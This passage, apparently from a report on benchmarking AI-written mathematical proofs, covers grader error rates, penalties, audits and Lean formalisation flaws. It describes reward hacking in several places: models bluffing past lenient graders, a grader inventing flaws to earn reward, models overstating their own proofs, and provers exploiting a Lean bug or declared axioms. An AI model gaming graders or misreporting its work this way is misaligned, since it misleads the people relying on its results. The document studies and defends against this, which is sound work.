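| ProofCouncil | 3 | $189 | $670 |

In June, reading a solution from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about 65 times as much as generating it. By October, the ratio for GPT-6 Astra was about 185, mostly because generating solutions had become cheaper. The reading cost for the third batch assumes 45 submissions, or 1.3 person-days each. At that rate, Siege's five abstentions saved the referees nearly seven days of work, but Siege gets no credit for this if the score is the number of correct solutions.

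### Who pays, and how grading could keep up

First Proof gets part of its funding from the companies whose systems it tests. Its third batch had support from the US defence research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI for Math Fund and Google.org, as well as unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. To limit the conflict of interest, the foundation doesn't use company donations to pay its editors or directors, and it publishes the solutions and referee reports. A university group running its own benchmark would need similar donors or many volunteers.

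Developers could instead pay a deposit for each submission and get it back only if the proof is correct. If a correct result is worth $770 to a developer and the deposit is also $770, submitting is worthwhile only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. But a large company would hardly notice the deposit, while an academic team might be unable to afford it. First Proof's organisers already worry that the price of computing could become a barrier to basic research.

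Outside benchmarks, the number of AI-generated proofs is growing much faster than the number of referees. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, and estimates very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000 to generate. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, which leaves around 216 without one. At 1.5 person-days each, checking those would take 30 referees about 11 days. This estimate is probably too low, because First Proof's referees read at most 12 pages per solution and had a human proof to compare it with.

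Withholding failed attempts greatly reduces the work of grading when a model tries thousands of problems. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000. If the company had released an attempt at every one, 30 referees would have needed about 200 working days to read them all. Even the selected results included mistakes, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

A program can also screen solutions before anyone reads them. In *QED* (2026), a language model checked 214 candidate proofs and passed 17, all of which experts accepted. This screening cut the number of proofs to read by 92%. The result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so a benchmark that screens this way should have experts read a random sample of the rejects.

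Graders can also save time by getting a second expert's opinion only when the first two ratings disagree. For *ProofLoom* (2026), a human expert and a language model independently rated each of 105 pieces of formal mathematics from 1 to 7, and a second expert reviewed only the pieces whose ratings differed. If the first expert and the model make the same mistake, this method misses it because nobody reviews the ratings they agree on.

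If there are still too many solutions, referees can grade a random sample. Suppose a system submits 100 proofs, 70 of them correct, and referees read 25. Their estimate of its precision will have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The penalty for wrong proofs deters guessing as much as it would if referees read every proof, provided that the system can't tell which ones they will read. Sampling reduces the expected reward for a correct proof and the expected loss for a wrong one by the same factor, so the minimum confidence at which submitting a proof is worthwhile stays the same.

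## Grading proofs with language models

Many benchmarks save experts' time by having a language model grade the proofs. Both the grader's error rates and the penalty affect how much such a benchmark rewards bluffing.

### What the grader sees and returns

For IMO-Bench's 60 proof problems, Luong and colleagues built a grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme for that problem and the proof to be marked. They prompt the model to verify every step and to watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a score of 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0. Only progress listed in the marking scheme can earn a score of 1, so padding a failed proof with routine steps gains little.

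*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader that is given only the problem and the proof, since an open problem has no reference solution. The grader lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. It is instructed not to accept a citation in place of a proof, which prevents a model from getting credit by inventing a convenient theorem. This rule suits olympiad problems better than research, where mathematicians routinely rely on published theorems.

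Graders can also mark proofs against a list of checkpoints, but the total score may be high even when some proofs are unfinished. On 51 tasks with 331 hidden checkpoints, *PACE* got an aggregate score of 75.16 but completed only 20 of the proofs.

A model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so evaluators often run several checks and combine the results. Seven checks might each give a proof 7 points, while an eighth finds a fatal gap and gives 0.

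| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 6.1 out of 7 |
| Majority vote | Pass |
| Minimum | 0 |

Taking the minimum score across several checks is the right rule if the lowest-scoring check found a real error, because one false step invalidates a proof. But if that check reported a gap that does not exist, a correct proof fails.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) use all of these ideas in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, stops searching when 16 checks unanimously accept a proof, and chooses between finished proofs by averaging 48 scores. For their experiments, they used a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. If the jury's scores differ by more than two points, each model grades the proof again after reading the others' assessments. The final grade is the jury's lowest score.

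### How often graders are wrong

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7%. Of the proofs that the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, the lowest share of the seven, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

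Newer graders still miss many errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-labelled proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 caught most of the wrong proofs but also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the correct proofs but also 62% of the wrong ones. These proofs are harder to judge than average because the team kept those on which a grader's repeated verdicts disagreed.

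The most recent figures come from the Ramanujan Challenge, a public contest in the summer of 2026 with eight number theory problems whose proofs were unpublished. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each grade 137 submitted proofs. The reported false positive rate of 7.1% is a share of all verdicts. Only 83 of the 137 proofs were wrong or incomplete, so the graders accepted about 12% of these flawed proofs. They rejected 28% of the correct ones.

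| Grader | Test set | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | Correct proofs accepted (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 75% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AdvancedMathBench | 62% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AdvancedMathBench | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | AdvancedMathBench | 27% | 79% |
| Three models pooled | Ramanujan Challenge | 12% | 72% |
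| The same three with the pipeline | Ramanujan Challenge | 8% | 64% |

(The true acceptance rates for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro follow from their overall pass rates, 90.2% and 74.1%.)

In the pipeline in the last row, the model summarises the proof and any supporting code separately, lists the problems in each and compares the two summaries before giving a verdict. This made the graders stricter but no more accurate on proofs, where their agreement with the human verdicts fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. On the code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. A single person judged each part of a submission, with AI summaries available, so the human verdicts contain errors too.

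A grader can also reject a wrong proof for a bad reason. Kong's team therefore reports a stricter score that counts a verdict only if its explanation matches the experts' analysis. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on correct and wrong proofs. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 65.1. It rejected 70.6% of the wrong proofs, but only 55.8% with a sound explanation.

### Which errors graders miss

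Model graders tend to check whether each step looks right but overlook whether the steps together form a proof. In QEDBench, one solution assumed what it was meant to prove, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. An expert gave it half marks, but all seven models gave it full marks. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in AdvancedMathBench, 74 contained faulty reasoning and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

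Language-model graders can also give partial marks to answers that prove nothing. One response only restated the theorem and introduced a proof of both directions before breaking off mid-word. Experts scored such fragments 0, but five graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75. If a benchmark adds up partial marks from a grader like this, a system scores higher by starting a proof than by answering that it has none.

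Language models also reject correct proofs, usually because they grade too pedantically. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it treated ordinary omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless notation as real faults. Leniency also varies by subject. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick graded combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than experts did on average, while Grok 4 graded complex analysis proofs 0.15 lower. A benchmark that mixes subjects may therefore favour systems that are good at the leniently graded ones.

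More detailed instructions don't seem to fix this. Gonzalez's team gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalized using advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between its grades and those of the experts, who used the looser scheme, fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, so most of the extra strictness apparently had no effect on its grading.

Training on expert verdicts works better. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 8 billion parameters on their Open Proof Corpus, and it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging whether proofs were correct. The best prover is not necessarily the best grader. On 31 problems where Kong's team could compare the two skills, models that wrote better proofs were clearly better at rejecting wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the correlation with overall grading was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers rejected too many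 valid proofs.

### Why a high correlation can hide these errors

Luong's team compared its grader with human experts on 14 public models. The correlation between the average scores that the grader and the experts gave each model was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87. Grading individual proofs was much harder than these correlations suggest. When the team asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, the best model, o3, got 54.0% right.

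Part of the gap arises because the models in the second test had no reference solution or marking scheme. The rest comes from averaging. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones. If a share c of a system's proofs is correct, its measured pass rate is

0.95c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.6 + 0.35c.

| Proofs that are really correct | Measured pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
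| 80% | 88% |

Plotted against the true rates, the measured rates lie on a straight line, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1, even though the grader accepts most wrong proofs.

A grader can pass nearly the same share of proofs as experts do and still misjudge many of them. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs in QEDBench, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. But it rejected 12.3% of the correct proofs and accepted 39.6% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in its pass rate. The experts had failed about 18% of the proofs it passed.

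The grader's errors don't change the ranking in the table because every system submits a proof for every problem and the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. The ranking can reverse once some systems abstain. With the same grader and no penalty for wrong proofs, a system that proves 50 of 100 theorems and declines the rest scores 47.5 on average. A system that proves 40 and submits invalid proofs for the other 60 averages 74, with 38 points from the valid proofs and 36 from the invalid ones. A benchmark that gives credit for abstaining should therefore publish its grader's error rates on individual proofs, not just a correlation.

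### What grading errors do to the penalty

As with wrong answer keys, submitting pays when the probability p that the proof is correct satisfies

p > (t − f) / (s − f).

With a stated threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. If a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, submitting a proof raises the expected score when its probability p of being correct is above 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. If the grader accepts 60% of wrong proofs, that cutoff drops to about 0.43. If it accepts more than 75% of them, submitting always raises the expected score, even for a proof that the system has identified as wrong.

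The measured error rates give very different thresholds for the same stated penalty:

| Grader | Submitting pays above (t = 50%) | Submitting pays above (t = 75%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Always pays | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Always pays | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 93% |
| Three models pooled | 64% | Never pays |

In the last row, submitting never pays at t = 75% because the graders accept only 72% of correct proofs.

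A designer who has measured s and f can correct for them. If she wants systems to submit when they are at least 75% sure, she can set t to 0.75s + 0.25f, the probability that a proof with a 75% chance of being correct will pass. This gives t = 0.66 and a penalty of about 1.9 for GPT-5.5, and t = 0.88 and a penalty of about 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. The correction assumes that the tested systems' wrong proofs are about as convincing as those used to measure f, which may stop being true once developers optimise for the grader.

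### When the grader's mark becomes the training reward

Reinforcement learning typically compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a theorem is too hard for the model and all 16 of its attempts are wrong. A perfect grader gives each of them 0, which leaves nothing to reinforce. A grader that wrongly accepts 5% of such proofs will accept at least one of the 16 with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, if its mistakes are independent. Training on this theorem then reinforces only the behaviour that led the grader to accept a wrong proof.

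A model trained on thousands of hard problems could learn to replace the difficult step of a proof with a confident assertion, because the grader misses the gap. The false acceptance rate would then rise during training, so a rate measured beforehand would be too low. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that lenient graders could reinforce persuasive but invalid proofs in this way, but they leave measuring the effect to future work.

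The Nemotron results are more reassuring. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of their model on 9,597 problems, using a grader's marks as the reward. As the reward rose, the marks that GPT-5.5 gave the model on a separate set of 133 problems rose too. If the model had learned only to exploit quirks of its own grader, the marks from a different company's model probably wouldn't have risen.

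But different graders can share a weakness. At the 2026 IMO, the system's own checks and the jury of three other models both scored its six solutions at roughly 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave it 30, enough for a gold medal. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each.

Even without training, a system that searches for a proof by submitting many attempts to the grader can also find a wrong one that the grader accepts. If it generates 100 wrong proofs and each has a 1.1% chance of being accepted, the grader will accept at least one 67% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. A benchmark should therefore not use a grader that the competing systems can query while they search.

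### Requiring many checks to agree

The obvious defence against a lenient grader is to check each proof many times and accept it only if it passes every check. Moshkov's team tested this on 300 proofs, using the general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions with extra training in proofs, one trained on examples and the other by reinforcement learning. The three-model jury decided which proofs were correct, so the error rates below are relative to the judgments of other language models, not those of experts.

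| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release, all 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, all 8 checks | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on examples, all 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

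Strict agreement nearly eliminated false acceptances but rejected 81% of correct proofs. This was tolerable because the system used the rule only to decide when to stop searching. A rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could improve it or submit it if nothing better turned up. In a benchmark, a rejection is final. A correct proof would have only a 19% chance of being accepted, so submitting would never raise the expected score at a threshold of 50%, or even 20%.

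Repeating a check helps less than it would if each check made independent mistakes. Kong's team trained its own grader and tested it on 94 proofs that it hadn't used in training. A single check accepted 23% of the wrong proofs and 81.4% of the correct ones. If eight checks made independent mistakes, requiring all of them to approve would accept about 0.0008% of the wrong proofs and 19% of the correct ones. When the team tested this, requiring all eight approvals accepted 15% of the wrong proofs and 79.4% of the correct ones. Both rates fell less than they would have with independent mistakes because the eight checks mostly gave the same verdict.

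Checks from differently trained models are more useful. In the Nemotron test, the version trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs by itself. Adding eight checks from the version trained by reinforcement learning removed six of them, while adding eight checks from the general release removed only two.

Some errors pass every check, so no voting rule can catch them. Of the 25 proofs that all 16 checks accepted, the jury gave full marks to 23 and 6 points to one with a minor gap. The remaining proof got 0 because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold and reached a result that an explicit counterexample refutes. The general release had also accepted this proof in all eight of its checks.

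### Checking the grader's criticisms

Training a grader also creates an incentive problem. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their grader for matching the experts' scores, but realised that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and making up the flaw. For the circle problem, it could correctly mark down a proof that never shows that the crossings are distinct, but justify the low score with the false claim that five points don't make ten lines.

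The team's solution was to add a second grading model that checks whether each flaw reported by the first exists and whether the flaws justify the score. The first model's reward is the accuracy of its score multiplied by the quality of its criticism, so a right score with an invented reason earns little or nothing. The average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, the second model judged quality both for the reward and for these averages, so some of the gain may come from the first model learning to write what the second rates highly, rather than better criticism.

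Kong and colleagues' test is more independent because they compared their grader's final verdicts with experts' labels. Rewarding the grader for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts raised the share of wrong proofs it caught from 67.3% to 72.1% and hardly changed its acceptance of correct proofs. The test included only 94 proofs, so the improvement amounts to a few proofs at most.

Checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw, so the same idea can reduce the work of labelling proofs. Shao's team ran many checks on each new proof, then ran further checks on every flaw reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no check found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and spot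 checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao's team also changed what it rewarded the proof-writing model for. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call its proof correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's mark and 0.24 to the accuracy of the model's assessment. If the written assessment is otherwise sound, the rewards are:

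| Grader's mark for the proof | Model's own mark | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model now scores higher for admitting that its proof is wrong than for calling it correct and being caught by the grader. Suppose the grader will accept the proof with probability a. The model scores a on average if it calls the proof correct, and 0.76a + 0.24(1 − a) if it calls the proof wrong. The first is larger when a is above 50%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. But honesty stops being the better strategy if the grader accepts more than half of all wrong proofs, because the model then scores higher by calling a proof correct even when it knows the proof is wrong.

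After this training, the model usually identified the real flaws in its solutions to problems it couldn't fully solve. When it graded 32 of its own attempts and chose the best, the chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt. With a large amount of computing, it earned 118 of 120 points from expert graders on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates. It isn't clear how much the self-assessment reward contributed, since Moshkov's team set that reward's weight to zero and still reached gold-medal level at the IMO.

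A benchmark that gives partial credit for proofs labelled incomplete should require the system to state specifically what is missing. Otherwise, a system could get the credit by submitting an empty proof and labelling it incomplete.

### Having experts audit a sample

Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checking, not in place of it. An audit is one way to do this. Suppose a grader passes 150 of a system's 200 proofs and fails 50. Experts read 30 of the passed proofs, chosen at random, and find that 6 are wrong. They also read 10 of the failed ones and find that 1 is correct. The estimated number of correct proofs is

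150 × 24/30 + 50 × 1/10 = 125,

or 62.5%, compared with the grader's 75%. The standard error is about 6 percentage points.

Reading 40 proofs costs about $31,000 at the $770 per proof estimated for First Proof's June batch, and reading all 200 would cost $154,000. If the experts had ignored the grader and read 40 randomly chosen proofs, the standard error would have been nearly 8 points. The grader improves the estimate only modestly because it is wrong so often.

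The evaluator should audit each system separately. Flawed proofs from different systems mislead graders in different ways, so a correction based on one system's proofs could be badly wrong for another. She should repeat the audit when new models arrive, since they may have been trained against similar graders.

Audits can restore the penalty as well as correct the average. Suppose the stated penalty is 3 and the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones. A wrong proof then costs a system only 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 points on average, where a perfect grader would make it cost 3. If experts read a random fifth of the accepted proofs, the organisers can close the gap by deducting 19 points for each wrong one they find:

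0.6 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 19 − 0.4 × 3 = −3.

Submitting a proof then raises a system's expected score only if its confidence is above 79%, close to the intended 75%, instead of 43%. But with a deduction this large, a single audited proof can decide a system's rank, and a correct system loses 20 points if an expert makes a mistake. A second expert should therefore confirm every error before the organisers apply the deduction.

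## Checking proofs by computer

Experts and language models both accept some wrong proofs, so a benchmark that relies on their judgment needs penalties and audits. A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs. But someone first has to translate each problem into a formal language, and a mistake in the translation can make the problem trivial or impossible.

### A Lean statement and its proof

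This Lean theorem shows that the square of an even number is even:

```
theorem square_even (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨k * n, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The statement, which ends at `:=`, is that if a natural number n is even (hypothesis h), then n × n is even. Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The second line therefore uses h to get a number k with n = k + k. The third line uses k × n as r for n × n, and the command `ring` checks by algebra that n × n = k × n + k × n. If the author wrote k × k instead, the two sides would be 4k² and 2k², and Lean would reject the proof.

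Commands like `ring` build a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the problem the benchmark's writer had in mind.

A benchmark also has to stop systems from getting around the kernel. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a file compile with part of the proof missing, and a file can declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean versions before 4.20.0 also had a bug that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a theorem. Ammanamanchi's team found that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug.

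The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* therefore uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, which is designed to catch submitters who try to cheat. Comparator compiles each submission in isolation and checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the benchmark's own copies. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. A wrong proof could still pass if the kernel or Comparator has a bug, but this should be very rare.

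### Why a failed proof needs no penalty

FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures for AI systems to prove or disprove in Lean. If systems only had to say whether each conjecture was true, random guessing would get 34 right on average. Here a correct guess earns nothing without a Lean proof, and the best of the first five systems tested solved 2.

A failed proof also misleads nobody, because the checker rejects it before any mathematician spends time on it. A system can run the checker itself and submit only what passes, so a penalty for failed proofs would change almost nothing.

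Attempts and spending need limits instead. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of proving a theorem in each independent attempt. With 100 attempts, its chance rises to 95%. Every success is a real proof, whereas repeated attempts at a final answer produce lucky guesses. But the score depends heavily on how much the developer spent. The organisers should fix the number of attempts and the budget before the first run, then report the result for every problem. FrontierMath Erdős limits money and time, while ProofBench, a Lean benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, allows each model 40 turns per problem.

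Even with a budget, a system has to decide when to give up. If a proof is worth V dollars to a user, spending another $300 is worthwhile only when the chance of it producing the proof is above 300/V. For a proof worth $10,000, the threshold is 3%. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for stopping early, so a system has no reason to do so. A benchmark can measure this judgement by reporting the cost per solved problem next to the score.

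### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 of them were open. Bloom chose the ones that he found most interesting and that seemed most difficult, including only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. His selection became 68 conjectures covering 65 problems.

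The paper starts from Terence Tao's criticisms of the evidence on AI and research mathematics. One is that "successes are announced and failures are not", so the success rate is unknown. Announcements also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. The paper adds that nobody had compared different models systematically on the same problems. Fixing the list of problems and the budget in advance addresses most of these concerns, and choosing open problems means that no complete solution exists for a model to copy.

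A count of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number attempted. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. OpenAI did give the number attempted for its larger October release, which had 372 results from about 4,000 problems. The success rate was about 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions, since Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372.

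Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

With so few successes, chance could explain part of the gap. A model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would solve none about 13% of the time. However, Epoch AI made extra attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup, and these suggest its two solutions were not flukes.

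| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

An announcement containing only this table would understate what the solutions cost. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, and 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures solved none of them. The benchmark run itself cost about $10,000 per solved problem.

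Even a budget fixed in advance can be enforced incorrectly. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded Astra's $405 disproof of Problem 1, which would have raised its score to 3 of 68. The correction couldn't undo the effect on Astra's pacing, because a tool had overstated how much money the model had left.

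By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. These solutions don't count towards any model's score unless they came from an official run, but later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If all 17 are dropped, 51 remain, and Astra scores zero on them because both conjectures it solved are among the 17. The filter removes the problems that turned out to be easiest, so scores with and without it aren't comparable.

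### Errors in the statement

Suppose a benchmark asks for a proof that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the translator writes:

`theorem no_cubes (a b c : ℕ) : a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3`

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. If the benchmark accepts only proofs, nobody can solve the problem. If it also accepts disproofs, as FrontierMath Erdős does, a system can earn the point by setting all three numbers to 0. The correct version must assume that a and b are positive.

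Lean's arithmetic has other traps. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Translators also leave out parts of problems. Ammanamanchi's team describes a problem that asked for an inequality and its cases of equality, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. The system Aristotle solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

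The team ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the program certified a defect, for example by finding a counterexample or by showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. These totals count some problems several times because many versions are copies of one another. The table lists selected versions.

| Benchmark version | Problems | Warnings | Certified defects |
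| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most warnings concern possible problems, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and many are harmless. ProverBench looks worst mainly because of 199 findings about axioms or placeholders. If a problem file declares the claim as an axiom, a system can "prove" it by citing the axiom, though a strict checker would reject that proof. The number of certified defects is a minimum, because these checks can't detect a statement that is true and provable but means something other than the original problem.

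Defective statements can lower or raise scores. The team corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. Pass rates fell on ProofNet, where many corrections strengthened statements that had been too weak.

Experts can find errors that make problems too easy by rereading a problem's statement whenever a system solves it. On FrontierMath Erdős, they would have had to reread two statements after the first run. This check is worthwhile because a single defective conjecture adds 1.5 percentage points to a score of 3%. Errors that make a problem impossible are harder to notice because the problem merely looks difficult.

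### Problems that ask for an answer

"Find all" problems have a loophole of their own. Take the problem of finding all real x with x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A careless translation has the system supply a set S and prove that S contains exactly the solutions. Lean then accepts this:

```
theorem find_all : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0 :=
  ⟨{x | x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 6 = 0}, fun x => Iff.rfl⟩
```

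The system has answered "the solutions are the numbers that solve the equation". The proof needs only the fact that every statement is equivalent to itself, and the numbers 2 and 3 never appear in it.

Even when a problem asks for a single number, a system can define that number as "the smallest n with the required property" without working it out, so the benchmark has to restrict how answers are written. For numerical answers, it can accept only digits. An answer like "all odd numbers and all powers of 2" has no such standard form, so the problem's writer can include it in the statement and ask only for the proof. This gives the answer away, but a system that can only guess still has nothing to submit.

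If a problem has only a few possible answers, a benchmark can state each as a separate conjecture. FrontierMath Erdős does this for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each value. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two, so one proof could settle three of the benchmark's 68 conjectures.

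### How well models spot a wrong statement

Reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof, and someone has to do it only once per problem, whereas human referees have to read new proofs from every system. But if the theorem uses definitions specific to the project, the reader has to check those too, because a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this reading. It contains 197 examples from 18 real Lean projects, each with an informal claim, its formal version and the definitions it depends on. In 110 of them the formal version doesn't match the claim. The most common fault is a mismatch in the conditions under which the claim applies, as with the missing "positive" in the cubes example.

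GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate of six models, at 82.7%. The researchers tried two prompts, a short instruction and a longer request for a structured comparison. The error rates below follow from their published figures.

| Prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol | Accuracy | Wrong statements missed | Correct statements flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short instruction | 82.7% | 19% | 14% |
| Structured comparison | 74.6% | 7% | 46% |

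Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 statements are wrong. With the short instruction, the model would flag about 21 statements and miss 2 of the wrong ones. With the structured comparison, it would flag about 50 and miss 1. The structured comparison is probably the better choice before a release, since an expert can read 50 statements and a missed error affects every later score.

GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels and a person reviewed only the cases where its label was uncertain, so the accuracy figures partly measure agreement between two OpenAI models. The study doesn't give error rates for human reviewers. GPT-5.2, an older model, had far more trouble with false alarms in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

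### Checked proofs and checked statements in OpenAI's release

The 42% of OpenAI's October release that came with complete Lean proofs may be a share of 719 manuscripts rather than of the 372 results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives the figure as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts. That would leave 419 manuscripts without a formal proof and nearly double the refereeing work estimated earlier.

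For the results with a Lean proof, Lean's kernel has checked that the proof establishes the formal statement. But on 10 October, Leech's team wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This can be easy to check. One result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, comes with a 199-page paper, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A specialist can read the formal statement and rely on Lean to check the proof.

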